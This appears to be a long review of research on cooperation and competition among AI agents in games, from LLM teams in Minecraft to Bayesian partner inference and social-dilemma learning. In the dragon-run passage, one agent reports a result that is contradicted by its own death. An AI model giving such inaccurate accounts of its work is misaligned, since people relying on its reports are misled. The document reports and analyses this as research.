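The four agents on the Gemini team began with nothing in a randomly generated world. Each ran on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and controlled its player by writing JavaScript programs for the bot library Mineflayer. The agents could send each other chat messages and read a shared set of notes. Their only assigned objective was to defeat the dragon, and they had to divide the work themselves. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

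Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour, and another, auratian, replied with a different plan. Soon one agent was scouting for food and beds, another had gone to mine diamonds, a third was smelting iron and making tools, and a fourth was preparing the portal to the Nether, a dangerous region where the team needed to collect materials. The agents changed jobs as the work changed, but they collaborated throughout.

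Some of the best cooperation came after auratian drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, the objects the team had to place in an underground portal to reach the dragon. Items dropped by a dead player disappear after a few minutes. Both auratian and janesick sent the nearest teammate, bulicame, the exact location and the deadline, and bulicame collected all twelve with two and a half minutes left. The agents also corrected each other's reports. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve units of blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

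The final fight took nearly 14 hours, partly because crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon. About 21 hours into the run, auratian realised this and worked out how to reach the crystals by climbing columns of dirt. The team destroyed all ten, and bulicame killed the dragon with an eighth of its own health left.

The run shows that language-model agents can cooperate for more than a day without anyone assigning them jobs. It is less clear how much the cooperation contributed, because the experiment did not test a single agent or four agents that could not communicate. Faldor and colleagues mention that a lone Claude Opus 5 agent had already killed the dragon at a higher difficulty, using 37 tools made for Minecraft. The Gemini agents had no such tools, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a team is evidently not essential to kill the dragon.

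Mineflayer also gave the agents some advantages over human players by providing data about blocks hidden behind rock and the dragon's internal state. Because all four agents had the same goal, the run provides no evidence about what they would do if only one could win.

### Fifty agents and no score

In Civ50, 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents had three hours to build a thriving civilisation, and they could send private messages and share files. Within 90 seconds, they had cut down almost every tree near their starting point. Ada, the agent listed first in the directory, became the leader. Monsters killed many agents on the first night, and 22 of the run's 34 deaths happened before the twentieth minute. After that, the agents spent much of their time in crowded shelters and had too little food.

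They responded by making rules for using their shared resources. Through its plans, Ada told the others to replant saplings, leave unripe wheat alone and preserve breeding pairs of animals. Another agent, Ines, kept a list of who was hungriest and approved individual pieces of fish. The group sent about 5,900 messages. According to 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, four agents once spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of fertilising a single wheat field.

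The Civ50 agents made rules, whereas the learning agents that stripped an orchard in 2017 recovered only once they began to fight. This comparison is limited because the Civ50 agents had much less reason to fight. They had a common goal and gained nothing by hoarding food, while the 2017 agents received a reward for every apple they ate. A Civ50 agent that starved came back to life without its belongings. A better comparison would give each agent a stake in its own survival, for example by telling it that only its own lifetime counts.

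In Bed Wars, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. The GPT agents attacked more and used more complex tactics, while the Claude agents mostly defended. When a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround, but some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. The difference in play was therefore partly a difference in debugging, though someone who saw only the match might have attributed it to aggression or teamwork.

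The third experiment used Mindustry, a different game that combines factory building with real-time strategy and tower defence. With 50 agents on each side, GPT beat Claude in six of seven matches. The researchers described the GPT side as a swarm that divided work into small tasks and exchanged messages constantly, and the Claude side as a group that had one leader and made decisions by consensus. They suggested that the swarm suited a game that demands quick reactions.

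Seven matches are too few to establish this. If the two sides were equally good, there would still be a 12.5 per cent chance that one of them would win at least six. Even if GPT was the better side, its style of organisation may not be the reason, because the models differed in many other ways. Testing whether style was the reason would require giving the same model both styles.

### Speed and scoring

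One objection to Minecraft is that it is slow. The game normally updates its world 20 times a second, so at one action per update, a billion steps in a single copy would take about 19 months. Craftax, a fast imitation, can run that many steps in less than an hour. Researchers can run many copies of Minecraft at once, but reinforcement learning from scratch still takes much more computation there than in a grid world.

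Language models avoid most of the problem of Minecraft's slowness because they know a lot about the game before they start. For them, it mainly limits how often researchers repeat an experiment. Faldor and colleagues estimate that their run cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price. Twenty runs in parallel would have cost about $10,400 and taken roughly as long as one, provided that they progressed at a similar rate. A large laboratory could easily afford this, so cost is a poor reason to rely on a single run. One run cannot show how reliably a team beats the dragon, because a team that succeeds only one time in twenty could still succeed on its first attempt.

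Another objection is that an open world has no score. The dragon run had a clear finish, which the game server recorded, but Civ50 had none. Civ50 could count as a failure because the agents hid in shelters, or as a success because they organised a food supply for 50, depending on what one means by "thriving".

Experimenters can add a score, as they did in MineCollab and *PillagerBench*. But a more exact score leaves agents less room to choose their own goals and form their own relationships, and that freedom is part of Minecraft's appeal. A compromise is to leave the goal open but measure the group's behaviour in several ways. For Civ50, researchers could apply the measures of equality and sustainability from the 2017 orchard to the food each agent ate, and compare settlements with different amounts of food.

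### Poor players or poor partners?

The most serious objection is that poor survival skills can look like poor cooperation. An agent may fail to deliver food because it is selfish, because it misunderstood the request or because a zombie killed it on the way. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentWorld* that Minecraft agents spend so much effort on finding their way and placing blocks that benchmark scores are a poor measure of collaboration.

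MineCollab reduces this problem by giving agents 47 high-level commands, including one for finding another player, walking over and handing them an item. Shu and colleagues go further and replace Minecraft with a simpler two-dimensional world in which agents take turns and a single command can carry out an entire fight or harvest. Their 100 main tasks require 3 to 20 agents with different abilities. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four models they tested, completed 52 per cent of these tasks.

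They also measured what share of a team's actions contributed to its success. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.320, which they interpret to mean that less than a third of its actions were useful. But failed tasks score zero by definition. If the average includes the 48 per cent of tasks that Gemini 3 Flash failed, its score on successful tasks was 0.320/0.52, or about 0.62. The same calculation gives between 0.57 and 0.65 for the other three models. Successful teams were therefore much less wasteful than the overall score suggests, and the models differed mainly in how often they succeeded.

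A different approach is to keep the survival game difficult and score cooperation separately. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) does this with alem, a benchmark built on Craftax-Coop. Some tasks require two or more agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. The game draws new combinations of these tasks in each episode, so agents can't memorise them.

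A single parameter, α, sets the difficulty. As it rises, more tasks require the whole team, agents have less time to hand over a job, and they become worse at jobs outside their speciality. At α = 0.9, the hard setting, an agent succeeds at another specialist's job 10 per cent of the time. The map stays the same, so researchers can make coordination harder without making the world harder to explore.

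The table gives the share of the maximum reward that teams earned on the hard setting. The last two rows are for agents that Tessera and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, using the best of four algorithms for each amount of training.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
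| Trained for 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored twice as high as the small Gemma model on ordinary tasks but less than half as high on coordination. Similarly, ten times as much training barely improved the trained agents' score on ordinary tasks but tripled their score on coordination.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents with and without communication. When they couldn't communicate, their coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent, while their ordinary score, which covers surviving and crafting, fell only from 13.8 to 11.6 per cent.

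This only partly answers the objection. Poor survival skill can't explain why a team survives well but coordinates badly, but it could fully explain why a team does both badly, because agents can't build something together until they have collected the materials. Alem also tests whether agents can work together rather than whether they choose to. Agents receive their own rewards, with a bonus for those who take part in a joint task, so they are seldom tempted to exploit each other.

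### The case for small games

The difficulty of separating skill from cooperation is one argument for starting with a game that requires almost no skill. In a small game, researchers can calculate what a selfish player should do and compare it with what an agent does. In Pig Chase, for instance, they can calculate exactly how likely a partner must be to cooperate before chasing becomes worthwhile, which no one can do for a Minecraft settlement.

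Small games also make it easier to identify what causes agents' behaviour. Disabling the beam in the 2017 apple-gathering game changed little except whether the agents could fight. In a Minecraft settlement, removing weapons would also affect hunting, defence against monsters and how far agents explored.

Another advantage is that games can be repeated. O'Neill and colleagues played their conquest game more than a thousand times, and some of their results were still uncertain. Civ50 and the dragon run each took place only once, so they provide examples of behaviour but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

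The main weakness of small games is that their designers must decide in advance what will matter. A payoff table, for instance, leaves out how hard each behaviour is to learn, which turned out to matter in Gathering and Wolfpack. Minecraft already contains many such complications, so experimenters don't have to think of them. In Civ50, fear of monsters affected farming, which affected rationing.

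Small games are better for establishing that an incentive causes a behaviour, while Minecraft is better for testing whether the effect persists when agents have many other things to do. For most questions about cooperation and competition, it makes sense to start with a small game, because an effect that researchers cannot reproduce there will be very hard to identify among 50 agents in an open world.

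### Trained agents and language models

Most of the recent Minecraft results come from language models that do no reinforcement learning in the game, whereas many MARLÖ entrants trained their agents on the contest's own games. Incentives affect these two kinds of agent differently. Rewards change a learning agent's policy over many episodes, while a language model is given its goal in the instructions and relies on behavior it learned elsewhere, which may or may not suit the incentives.

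For this reason, results about how learning proceeds usually don't transfer between reinforcement learning agents and language models. There is no reason to expect a language model with fixed weights to go through the same phases as the 2017 orchard agents. If a language model rations fish, that is no evidence that reinforcement learning would produce rationing.

Results about the game itself do apply to any player, such as whether sabotage in Mushroom War loses more than it gains, or whether a building task requires two agents at once. Both kinds of agent also seem to have difficulty with unfamiliar opponents. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the population an agent trains with determines which opponents it learns to handle. TactiCrafter had the same problem even though it learned only by keeping notes. After five episodes against one scripted team,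 it outscored that team by an average of 1.53 points but lost to other teams by 2.84.

Self-play had mixed effects on TactiCrafter. In Mushroom War, where the opponents' strategy matters little, 15 episodes against a copy of itself cut its average deficit against the scripted teams from 8 points to 1.8. In Dash & Dine, where their strategy matters more, TactiCrafter went from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 episodes. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting to its own strategies.

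Agents with nearly equal scores can have different abilities. On alem's hard setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the agents trained for a billion steps had almost identical coordination scores. But Gemini earned 7 per cent of the available reward for joint construction, which requires a long series of preparations, while the trained agents earned none. The trained agents had probably never completed the series by chance, so they had no success to learn from. Gemini could work out some of the preparations from general knowledge.

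### From Minecraft to elsewhere

The fourth premise has the least support. Faldor and colleagues argue that complex software projects demand the same long-term planning and coordination as the dragon run. This is plausible, since their agents wrote and tested code with the same tools they would use for software work. But the team did not attempt a software project, and Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft may have made the game easier than an unfamiliar task of similar length. When Microsoft announced the MARLÖ winners, Katja Hofmann, who led its Minecraft research, said that generalising even across variants of the contest's tasks and across different agents was "nowhere near solved". She said this years before current models, but later results from *PillagerBench* point to a similar problem.

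The way agents treat death in Minecraft may not transfer to other settings. During the dragon fight, all four Gemini agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other, because dying returned them to their beds and reset a dragon that had got stuck. This was sensible in Minecraft but would make little sense in most other settings. The Civ50 agents had just as little to lose by dying, but became so cautious that they abandoned many of their projects. The two groups used different models and had different goals, so the cause of the contrast is uncertain. It suggests that some agents adapt closely to the rules of the game, while others bring in a caution that the rules do not justify.

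A convincing direct test of the premise would measure how well many models cooperate in Minecraft and check whether those scores predict cooperation in other settings better than a general test of ability does. There is a little evidence from other games. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coordination score of the 13 language models in alem and was also a strong player in the conquest game. But one model's success in two games may reflect general ability, and the conquest game rewarded betrayal as well as cooperation.

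## Working out whether another player is cooperating

An agent in a mixed-motive game has to judge whether a co-player is helping or competing, but it sees only the co-player's moves, and the same move can serve either purpose. A Minecraft player who tunnels towards another may be coming to help or trying to reach the same iron first.

A move is evidence of cooperation only to the extent that a collaborator would be more likely to make it than a competitor would. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that uses this principle to infer who is cooperating among three hunters on a grid with two stags and two hares. A hare gives 1 point to the hunter who catches it. Catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who share 20 points. The program compares possible teams, such as all three hunters together, a pair without the third, or everyone alone. For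 each possibility, it calculates the best moves and assumes that hunters usually make them. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which possibility best explains the moves so far.

The program could often infer the teams from one move. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag but then turned back and went for a hare. This reversal changed the conclusions of both the program and people who watched the same scene. Whether one move is enough depends on the layout, because a step that suits both a stag hunter and a hare hunter doesn't change the odds. The program also had the exact value of each catch, which an agent in an open world may not have.

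### Teamwork between strangers

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) gives the example of a football match between people who have never played together. It defines the problem by three assumptions: the agent has not trained or agreed on a plan with its teammates, it cannot change how they make decisions, and their personal goals do not conflict with the common task. Mixed-motive games violate the last assumption, but many of the methods still apply because an agent can treat competing as another way a co-player might behave.

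A common method is to model co-players by *type*, which is a policy that a co-player might be following, such as "always chase the pig". The agent starts with a list of types and a probability for each. After every move, it raises the probability of the types that made the move likely and lowers the others. It then picks an action that suits the types it now considers probable. The types can come from an expert, from data or from reinforcement learning. Mirsky and colleagues mention one project that took its types from students' solutions to an assignment.

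### HogRider

HogRider, which won Microsoft's 2017 Pig Chase contest, used this method. Its builders, Xiong and colleagues, had an unusually simple list of types because the organisers supplied the partner and said how it worked. In each episode, the partner was a random player with probability 0.25 or a chaser with probability 0.75, and it never changed type during the episode. The random player went forward, turned left or turned right with equal probability, while the chaser always took the shortest path to the pig.

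Minecraft misreported about a quarter of the partner's moves. The team discovered this only when the agent was almost finished, and had to change how it updated the probabilities.

HogRider learned a separate policy for each type by Q-learning, using a table with an entry for each action in each situation. Pig Chase has about four million situations if one counts every position, direction and step number. Each episode took several seconds, so the agent could not visit them all. Xiong and colleagues therefore reduced the number to 60,000 by describing each situation with three distances, the number of steps taken, and whether the pig could be caught by one agent, by two, or not at all. In each situation, HogRider chose whether to chase the pig or leave, and whether to move at once or wait a few seconds for the pig to move somewhere better.

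The team also set the agent's initial estimates using a decision tree based on their own reasoning about the game. These estimates were good enough that ordinary random exploration made the agent worse at first. HogRider therefore tried an alternative action only if its estimated value was at least half that of the best action.

During a match, HogRider used its policy for random players if the probability that the other player was random was above a threshold, and its policy for chasers otherwise. It averaged 2.752 points per step, compared with 2.435 for the runner-up among the 81 teams and 1.681 for the third-placed team. Ten PhD candidates who played the game averaged 2.149.

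Writing for the organisers in *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*, Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche say that no approach was clearly superior and that many achieved very similar scores. This is hard to reconcile with the gap between second and third place, but it fairly describes the top two. With a standard Bayesian update, HogRider averaged 2.456, almost the same as the runner-up, so nearly all of its lead came from identifying its partner more reliably.

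The contest tested whether agents could recognise a willing partner but not whether they could recognise a rival, because neither type of partner was a competitor. A random player is useless as a partner, but it is not trying to reach the exit first.

### One move at a time

A simplified version of the problem shows how the update works. Suppose that a chaser always makes the one move that the shortest path requires, and call this the expected move. A random player makes it a third of the time. A quarter of the readings are false, and a false reading also shows the expected move a third of the time. The probabilities of seeing the expected move are then:

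- from a chaser: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 5/6
- from a random player: 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/3

An expected move multiplies the odds that the player is a chaser by (5/6)/(1/3), or 2.5. A contrary move has a probability of 1/6 if the player is a chaser and 2/3 otherwise, so it multiplies the odds by 0.25. The odds start at 3 to 1. One expected move raises them to 7.5 to 1, and a contrary move after that lowers them to about 1.9 to 1.

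An agent that ignored the false readings would go badly wrong here. It would assume that a chaser never makes a contrary move, so a single false reading could rule out "chaser" for the rest of the episode. HogRider had a similar problem with the standard update, as its accuracy with each type of partner shows:

| Update | Accuracy with chasers | Accuracy with random players | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
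| Standard Bayes | 57.8% | 95.5% | 2.456 |
| Allowing for false readings | 70.1% | 88.6% | 2.505 |
| Allowing for them, and softened | 96.1% | 86.3% | 2.752 |

With the softened update, one move can at most double or halve the probability of a type. In the simplified problem, when the partner already seems very likely to be a chaser, a contrary move would normally quadruple the small probability of "random", and an expected move would cut it by 60 per cent. After softening, a contrary move roughly doubles that probability and an expected move roughly halves it, so one expected move almost cancels one contrary move. Softening therefore favours the conclusion that the partner is a chaser, which fits the large gain in accuracy with chasers and the small loss with random players.

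The improvement over the unsoftened update suggests that at least one of Xiong and colleagues' assumptions was wrong, because no rule could have beaten that update on average if they had all been exactly right. False readings may have come in runs, for example, or chasers may have had several equally short paths to choose from.

### When a partner changes sides

The contest ruled out partners that change type during an episode, but an agent that assumes fixed types would be slow to recognize such a change. After ten moves expected of a chaser, the odds that the partner is a chaser are 3 × 2.5¹⁰, or about 28,600 to 1. If the partner then starts to behave randomly, the agent needs to see eight contrary moves in a row before the odds fall below even. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, so the agent may recognize the change too late for it to matter.

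The remedy is to allow for a switch before each new move. If p is the probability of "chaser" and the chance of switching is 5 per cent per step in either direction, p first becomes

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p),

and the agent then updates the odds as before. This keeps it from ever becoming too sure. However many expected moves it sees, the odds level off at about 28.6 to 1. The table gives the odds of "chaser" to 1 after ten expected moves and then a run of contrary ones.

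| Contrary moves in a row | Fixed types | 5% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28,600 | 28.6 |
| 1 | 7,150 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1,790 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Two contrary moves are now enough for the agent to think a chaser has probably switched, but false alarms are also more common. False readings make a loyal chaser appear to make a contrary move one time in six. Over the ten moves after those in the table, the agent has about a one-in-five chance of thinking at some point that a loyal chaser has probably switched. That chance is almost zero with fixed types.

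An agent can limit the harm from false alarms by waiting before it acts on them. Once the probability that its partner has switched passes one half, a switch is the better guess, but in Pig Chase the agent can still do better by continuing the chase with a partner who will probably leave. It should wait for a third or fourth contrary move before it gives up, depending on how long the chase takes. It should react earlier in a game where trusting a rival does a lot of damage.

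Mirsky and colleagues describe a similar remedy, in which beliefs drift back towards their starting values over time. Another approach is to detect the moment of change directly. *Ad Hoc Teamwork With Behavior Switching Agents* does this with a neural network that outperformed existing Bayesian detectors in a game where predators hunt prey together.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between speed and false alarms in a different setting. They trained two agents on a shared task for 20,000 episodes, changed what the reward was for, and tested whether detectors given only the team's returns could detect the change. The fastest detector raised its first alarm an average of 104 episodes after the change, but it had already raised 298 false alarms, about one every 67 episodes, so the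 later alarm could easily have been a coincidence. A more selective detector took 251 episodes and raised 11 false alarms beforehand. The most selective one raised no false alarms but detected the change in only one of three runs, more than 18,000 episodes late.

After noticing a change in another player's behavior, an agent must also find a good response. *CooT* (2025) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together, by replacing an agent's partner without warning. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to do as well with the new partner as it would have without the switch. This is fast for reinforcement learning, but too slow for an alliance that breaks down in the middle of an episode.

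Language models can respond to a change in an opponent's behaviour during a game, though not always well. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), a model played a repeated game against an opponent that switched from cooperating to defecting. The model's rate of cooperation fell sharply, by around 20 per cent. It then slowly recovered, which is a mistake if the opponent keeps defecting.

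### Unknown types, disguises and players who react

HogRider's list of types covered every co-player it could meet. In most games, a co-player may behave in a way that is not on the agent's list. Suppose a rival in Pig Chase heads straight for an exit, and each step differs from the one a chaser would take. After three steps, an agent with only the two contest types on its list would put the probability that the rival was moving at random at about 95 per cent. It would correctly infer that the rival was probably not chasing the pig, but would miss that it was heading for the exit.

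The agent could notice the error by comparing the types with each other and also checking how well the most likely one explains the moves. A random player would follow any particular three-move route only one time in 27. If no type fits, the agent can add a new one or adjust an old one to match what it has seen. Xiong and colleagues leave partners of unknown type to future work.

A list of types can also be too coarse. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) points out that teammates of the same type differ, and that most methods ignore this when they train an agent to respond to the type. The agent may then learn to rely on a feature of its training partners that other teammates of that type lack.

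A competitor that disguises itself is harder to detect. If it copies a collaborator's every move before a betrayal, those moves leave the odds that it is cooperating unchanged, so watching for longer does not help. The agent has to expect a switch when switching would benefit the other player. In the Pig Chase example, suppose the agent raises its estimate of the chance of a switch from 5 to 20 per cent for one step because its partner has come within reach of an exit. A single contrary move at that step would then bring the odds below even. A betrayal that succeeds in one move would still surprise the agent, so when the stakes are high it may need to protect itself before it has any evidence.

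The methods so far also treat the co-player as something to observe, but a co-player may be observing the agent and adjusting to it. According to Mirsky and colleagues, most methods for ad hoc teamwork are not designed for this. One difficulty is that an agent that adapts can be exploited. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to identify a co-player's strategy during an episode of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and to play the best reply to it. Other agents, trained against one of these, learned to extort it and took the larger share of the rewards, because an agent that always looks for the best reply will give in when giving in earns it more than resisting.

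Because co-players react, an agent can also test them. *ConventionPlay* (2026) concerns games in which partners must settle on one of several ways of working together, some of which bring higher rewards than others. Its agent first tries for a better arrangement and sees whether the partner follows. This increases its reward with partners who adapt but slightly reduces it with stubborn ones, because the agent cannot tell the two kinds apart at once. In one comparison, the expected loss was up to 5 per cent. Such a test is riskier in a mixed-motive game, where a partner may mistake it for a betrayal and retaliate.

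### Learning to deal with strangers

Many recent methods use neural networks in place of hand-written types. The simplest approach is to train one agent with many different partners, but *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that such an agent tends to learn one general strategy and use it with everyone. Some newer methods keep a library of strategies and check during the episode which one best explains the partner's recent actions. HogRider worked similarly, but with a shorter list.

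*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) tested whether agents could learn when cooperation is pointless. In one of its games, two agents on a grid can earn 1 point each by going to the same corner, but each agent values only some of the corners. An agent can instead earn 0.2 points alone from a tile in the centre, so it should head for a corner only if its teammate is more than 20 per cent likely to join it. Each agent can see a slightly unreliable signal of what its teammate wants.

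When the two agents had no corner in common, agents trained with any of the methods still chose corners too often. An agent trained with PPO, which has no special means of modelling others, chose the right tile less than 30 per cent of the time. The researchers' method, GRILL, did better by learning separately how to reach each goal and which goal to pursue. In a harder fruit-collecting game, GRILL agents pursued worthwhile goals more than 90 per cent of the time, but cooperated too little when they shared a goal.

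Another version of GRILL learned to predict its teammate's actions. In the fruit game, this raised the average return by only 5.5 per cent when the signal of the teammate's goals was clear, but by 95.2 per cent when the signal was very noisy and 142.6 per cent when there was none. Modelling a co-player is therefore most useful when its goals are hidden, as they usually are in a mixed-motive game.

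*JaxAHT* (2026) appears to contradict this, probably because everyone in its games shares one reward, so there are no conflicting goals to discover. It compared PPO with two methods that build an explicit model of the teammate. The models brought little or no benefit in a similar foraging game, helped in Overcooked, and hurt performance in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Even with a shared reward, an agent in Overcooked has to work out which job its partner is doing so that it can do the other one. In the other two games, an agent with a memory may learn all it needs about its partner without a separate model, and the extra training objective can interfere with learning.

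These experiments include no opponents. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to deal with unfamiliar teammates and opponents. The agent keeps a record of what other players did in past episodes. During play, it looks up the most similar situations, predicts what each teammate and opponent will do, and uses the predictions to set part of its policy network. The table compares the agent with the best of three earlier methods over four training runs, and gives the standard error for StarCraft and the standard deviation for the other games.

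| Test | New method | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, share won | 76% ± 6 | 58% ± 3 |
| Stag hunt, reward | 14.6 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, reward | 12.3 ± 0.56 | 9.8 ± 1.37 |
| Chicken, reward | 34 ± 7 | 27 ± 5 |

The advantage is clearest in StarCraft and the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it is smaller than the variation between runs. Training without a varied pool of co-players lowered the stag hunt score from 14.6 to 7.9, and removing the component that adjusts the policy network lowered it to about 7.

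A higher reward in the prisoner's dilemma could come from cooperating more or from exploiting others better, and the scores do not show which. The co-players in the tests also kept the same policy throughout. The agent had to work out what kind of unfamiliar player it faced, as HogRider did, but it never had to detect a collaborator becoming a competitor.

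## Training agents whose partners may become rivals

An agent that can tell when a partner has become a rival must also know how to respond. It can learn this in training, but mixed-motive games make training difficult in several ways.

### Partners that keep changing

Non-stationarity harms a learning agent because the agent estimates the value of actions from past rewards, and these estimates go out of date when a co-player changes its policy. In Pig Chase, ignoring step costs, chasing earns 12.5 points on average and leaving earns 3.75 when the partner chases half the time. If the partner shifts to chasing only one time in twenty, chasing earns 1.25 and leaving earns 2.63. The agent then switches to leaving, which changes the value of the partner's actions.

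A partner's change of role causes non-stationarity when the partner is also learning, because the moment it becomes a rival can shift. If the partner always fights zombies until dawn and then races for the diamond, an agent can learn this pattern like any other feature of the world. In the earlier zombie example, with a diamond worth 1 point, staying to fight is worth 1.35 points beside a loyal partner. It is worth nothing once the partner has learned to slip away during the fight, since the player left behind dies. A small change in the partner's policy can therefore make a large difference to the agent's return.

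### Which action earned the reward?

*Credit assignment* means working out which actions, by which agents, caused a reward. Suppose ten agents each receive the sum of what all ten earn, and their earnings vary independently and by the same amount. An agent's own earnings then account for only a tenth of the variation in its reward, so it needs about ten times as many episodes to detect an improvement in its own play as it would if it received only what it earned. This may partly explain why returns in Craftax fell further when agents shared rewards.

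Role changes make the problem worse because one action can help at first and do harm later. A player who protects its partner from zombies is more likely to survive the night, but it also keeps a rival alive for the race at dawn. The episode's return combines both effects with the luck of the race. A critic that has learned the value of reaching dawn, with or without a living rival, can remove much of that luck from the evaluation of the fight. But its estimates depend on how the rival behaves after dawn, so they become outdated as the rival learns.

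### Several ways to cooperate

Even players who want to cooperate may disagree about how. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, illustrate this with a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes:

| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
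| **First chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Always choosing Bach gives the highest total, and always choosing Stravinsky gives the most equal result. Alternating gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises their product, a criterion that John Nash proposed for bargaining. Mutual cooperation satisfies all three criteria in the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, so experiments on that game do not reveal the problem.

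The concert game also shows why self-play loses its guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games. In those games, every equilibrium is worth the same to a given player, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that value against any opponent, so if self-play reaches an equilibrium, the resulting policy is safe to use against strangers. In the concert game, one equilibrium is worth 4 to the first player and another is worth 2. If the players follow different equilibria, both get nothing.

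Stastny and colleagues tested this by training pairs of agents in 40 separate runs of a repeated version of the game. Agents from the same run earned an average of 2.69 and 1.34 points per round, while agents from different runs earned only 1.30 and 0.70 when paired.

A second method trained agents to cooperate and to punish partners who did not. In pairs that aimed for the highest total, one agent earned 3.97 and the other 1.01, while agents in pairs that aimed for equality earned 2.00 each. When the two kinds of agent were paired with each other, both earned 0.00 because each treated the other's way of cooperating as defection.

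One solution is for two agents to announce which arrangements they would accept and pick at random from those on both lists. But an agent that lists several can be exploited by one that lists only its favourite. Role changes make agreement harder because players may have to negotiate new terms each time. For example, players who have agreed on who keeps watch at night may still have to agree on who gets the diamond in the morning.

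### Skills that fall out of use

An agent can improve its response to betrayal only if someone betrays it during training. If its partners always cooperate, it may even lose an ability to retaliate that it already had, because training on other situations changes the same network weights that it uses to retaliate.

The closest evidence on whether agents forget how to reciprocate comes from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which studied agents dividing items that each valued differently. Agents trained by PPO with shared rewards did well with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them because they had not learned to retaliate. Since they never learned reciprocity, the result doesn't show whether agents can lose it. A direct test would take agents that already reciprocate, train them for a long time with partners that always cooperate, and then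 introduce a defector.

Role changes during training should protect against this kind of loss because the agent practices both helping and resisting. Role changes are most dangerous when an agent has trained for a long time with reliable partners and first meets a traitor after training.

### Why independent learners become selfish

A short calculation shows why agents that learn independently drift towards defection. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. If an agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is

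V = 3pq + (1 − p)(5q + 1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

The learning algorithm follows the gradient, which is the rate at which V changes as p rises:

dV/dp = −(1 + q).

This is negative for every q, so each update makes the agent less likely to cooperate, and the decline is faster when the partner is more cooperative.

Repeating the game helps only if the partner responds to what the agent does. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent has cooperated than after it has defected. Cooperating now costs 1 + q, but in the next round it raises the agent's expected payoff by r(4 − p), discounted by γ. Cooperation therefore pays when

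γr(4 − p) > 1 + q.

With γ at 0.96 and both players cooperating half the time, r must exceed about 0.45. Two untrained agents usually start with r close to zero, so they tend to learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) observed this drift toward mutual defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation was worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98.

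Language models start with some tendency to cooperate, but reinforcement learning can remove it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three social dilemmas, rewarding each agent for its own score. In all three games, average rewards ended at the level of greedy play.

In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. They privately receive different hands of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. After exchanging messages, each player asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Giving all the coins to the player with the winning hand earns each player 50 points per round on average.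 If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5. The trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

### Sharing rewards

The simplest remedy is to base each agent's reward partly on the other agents' payoffs. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma above receive the average of their two payoffs, the gradient becomes 1.5 − q, which is positive for every q, so each learns to cooperate.

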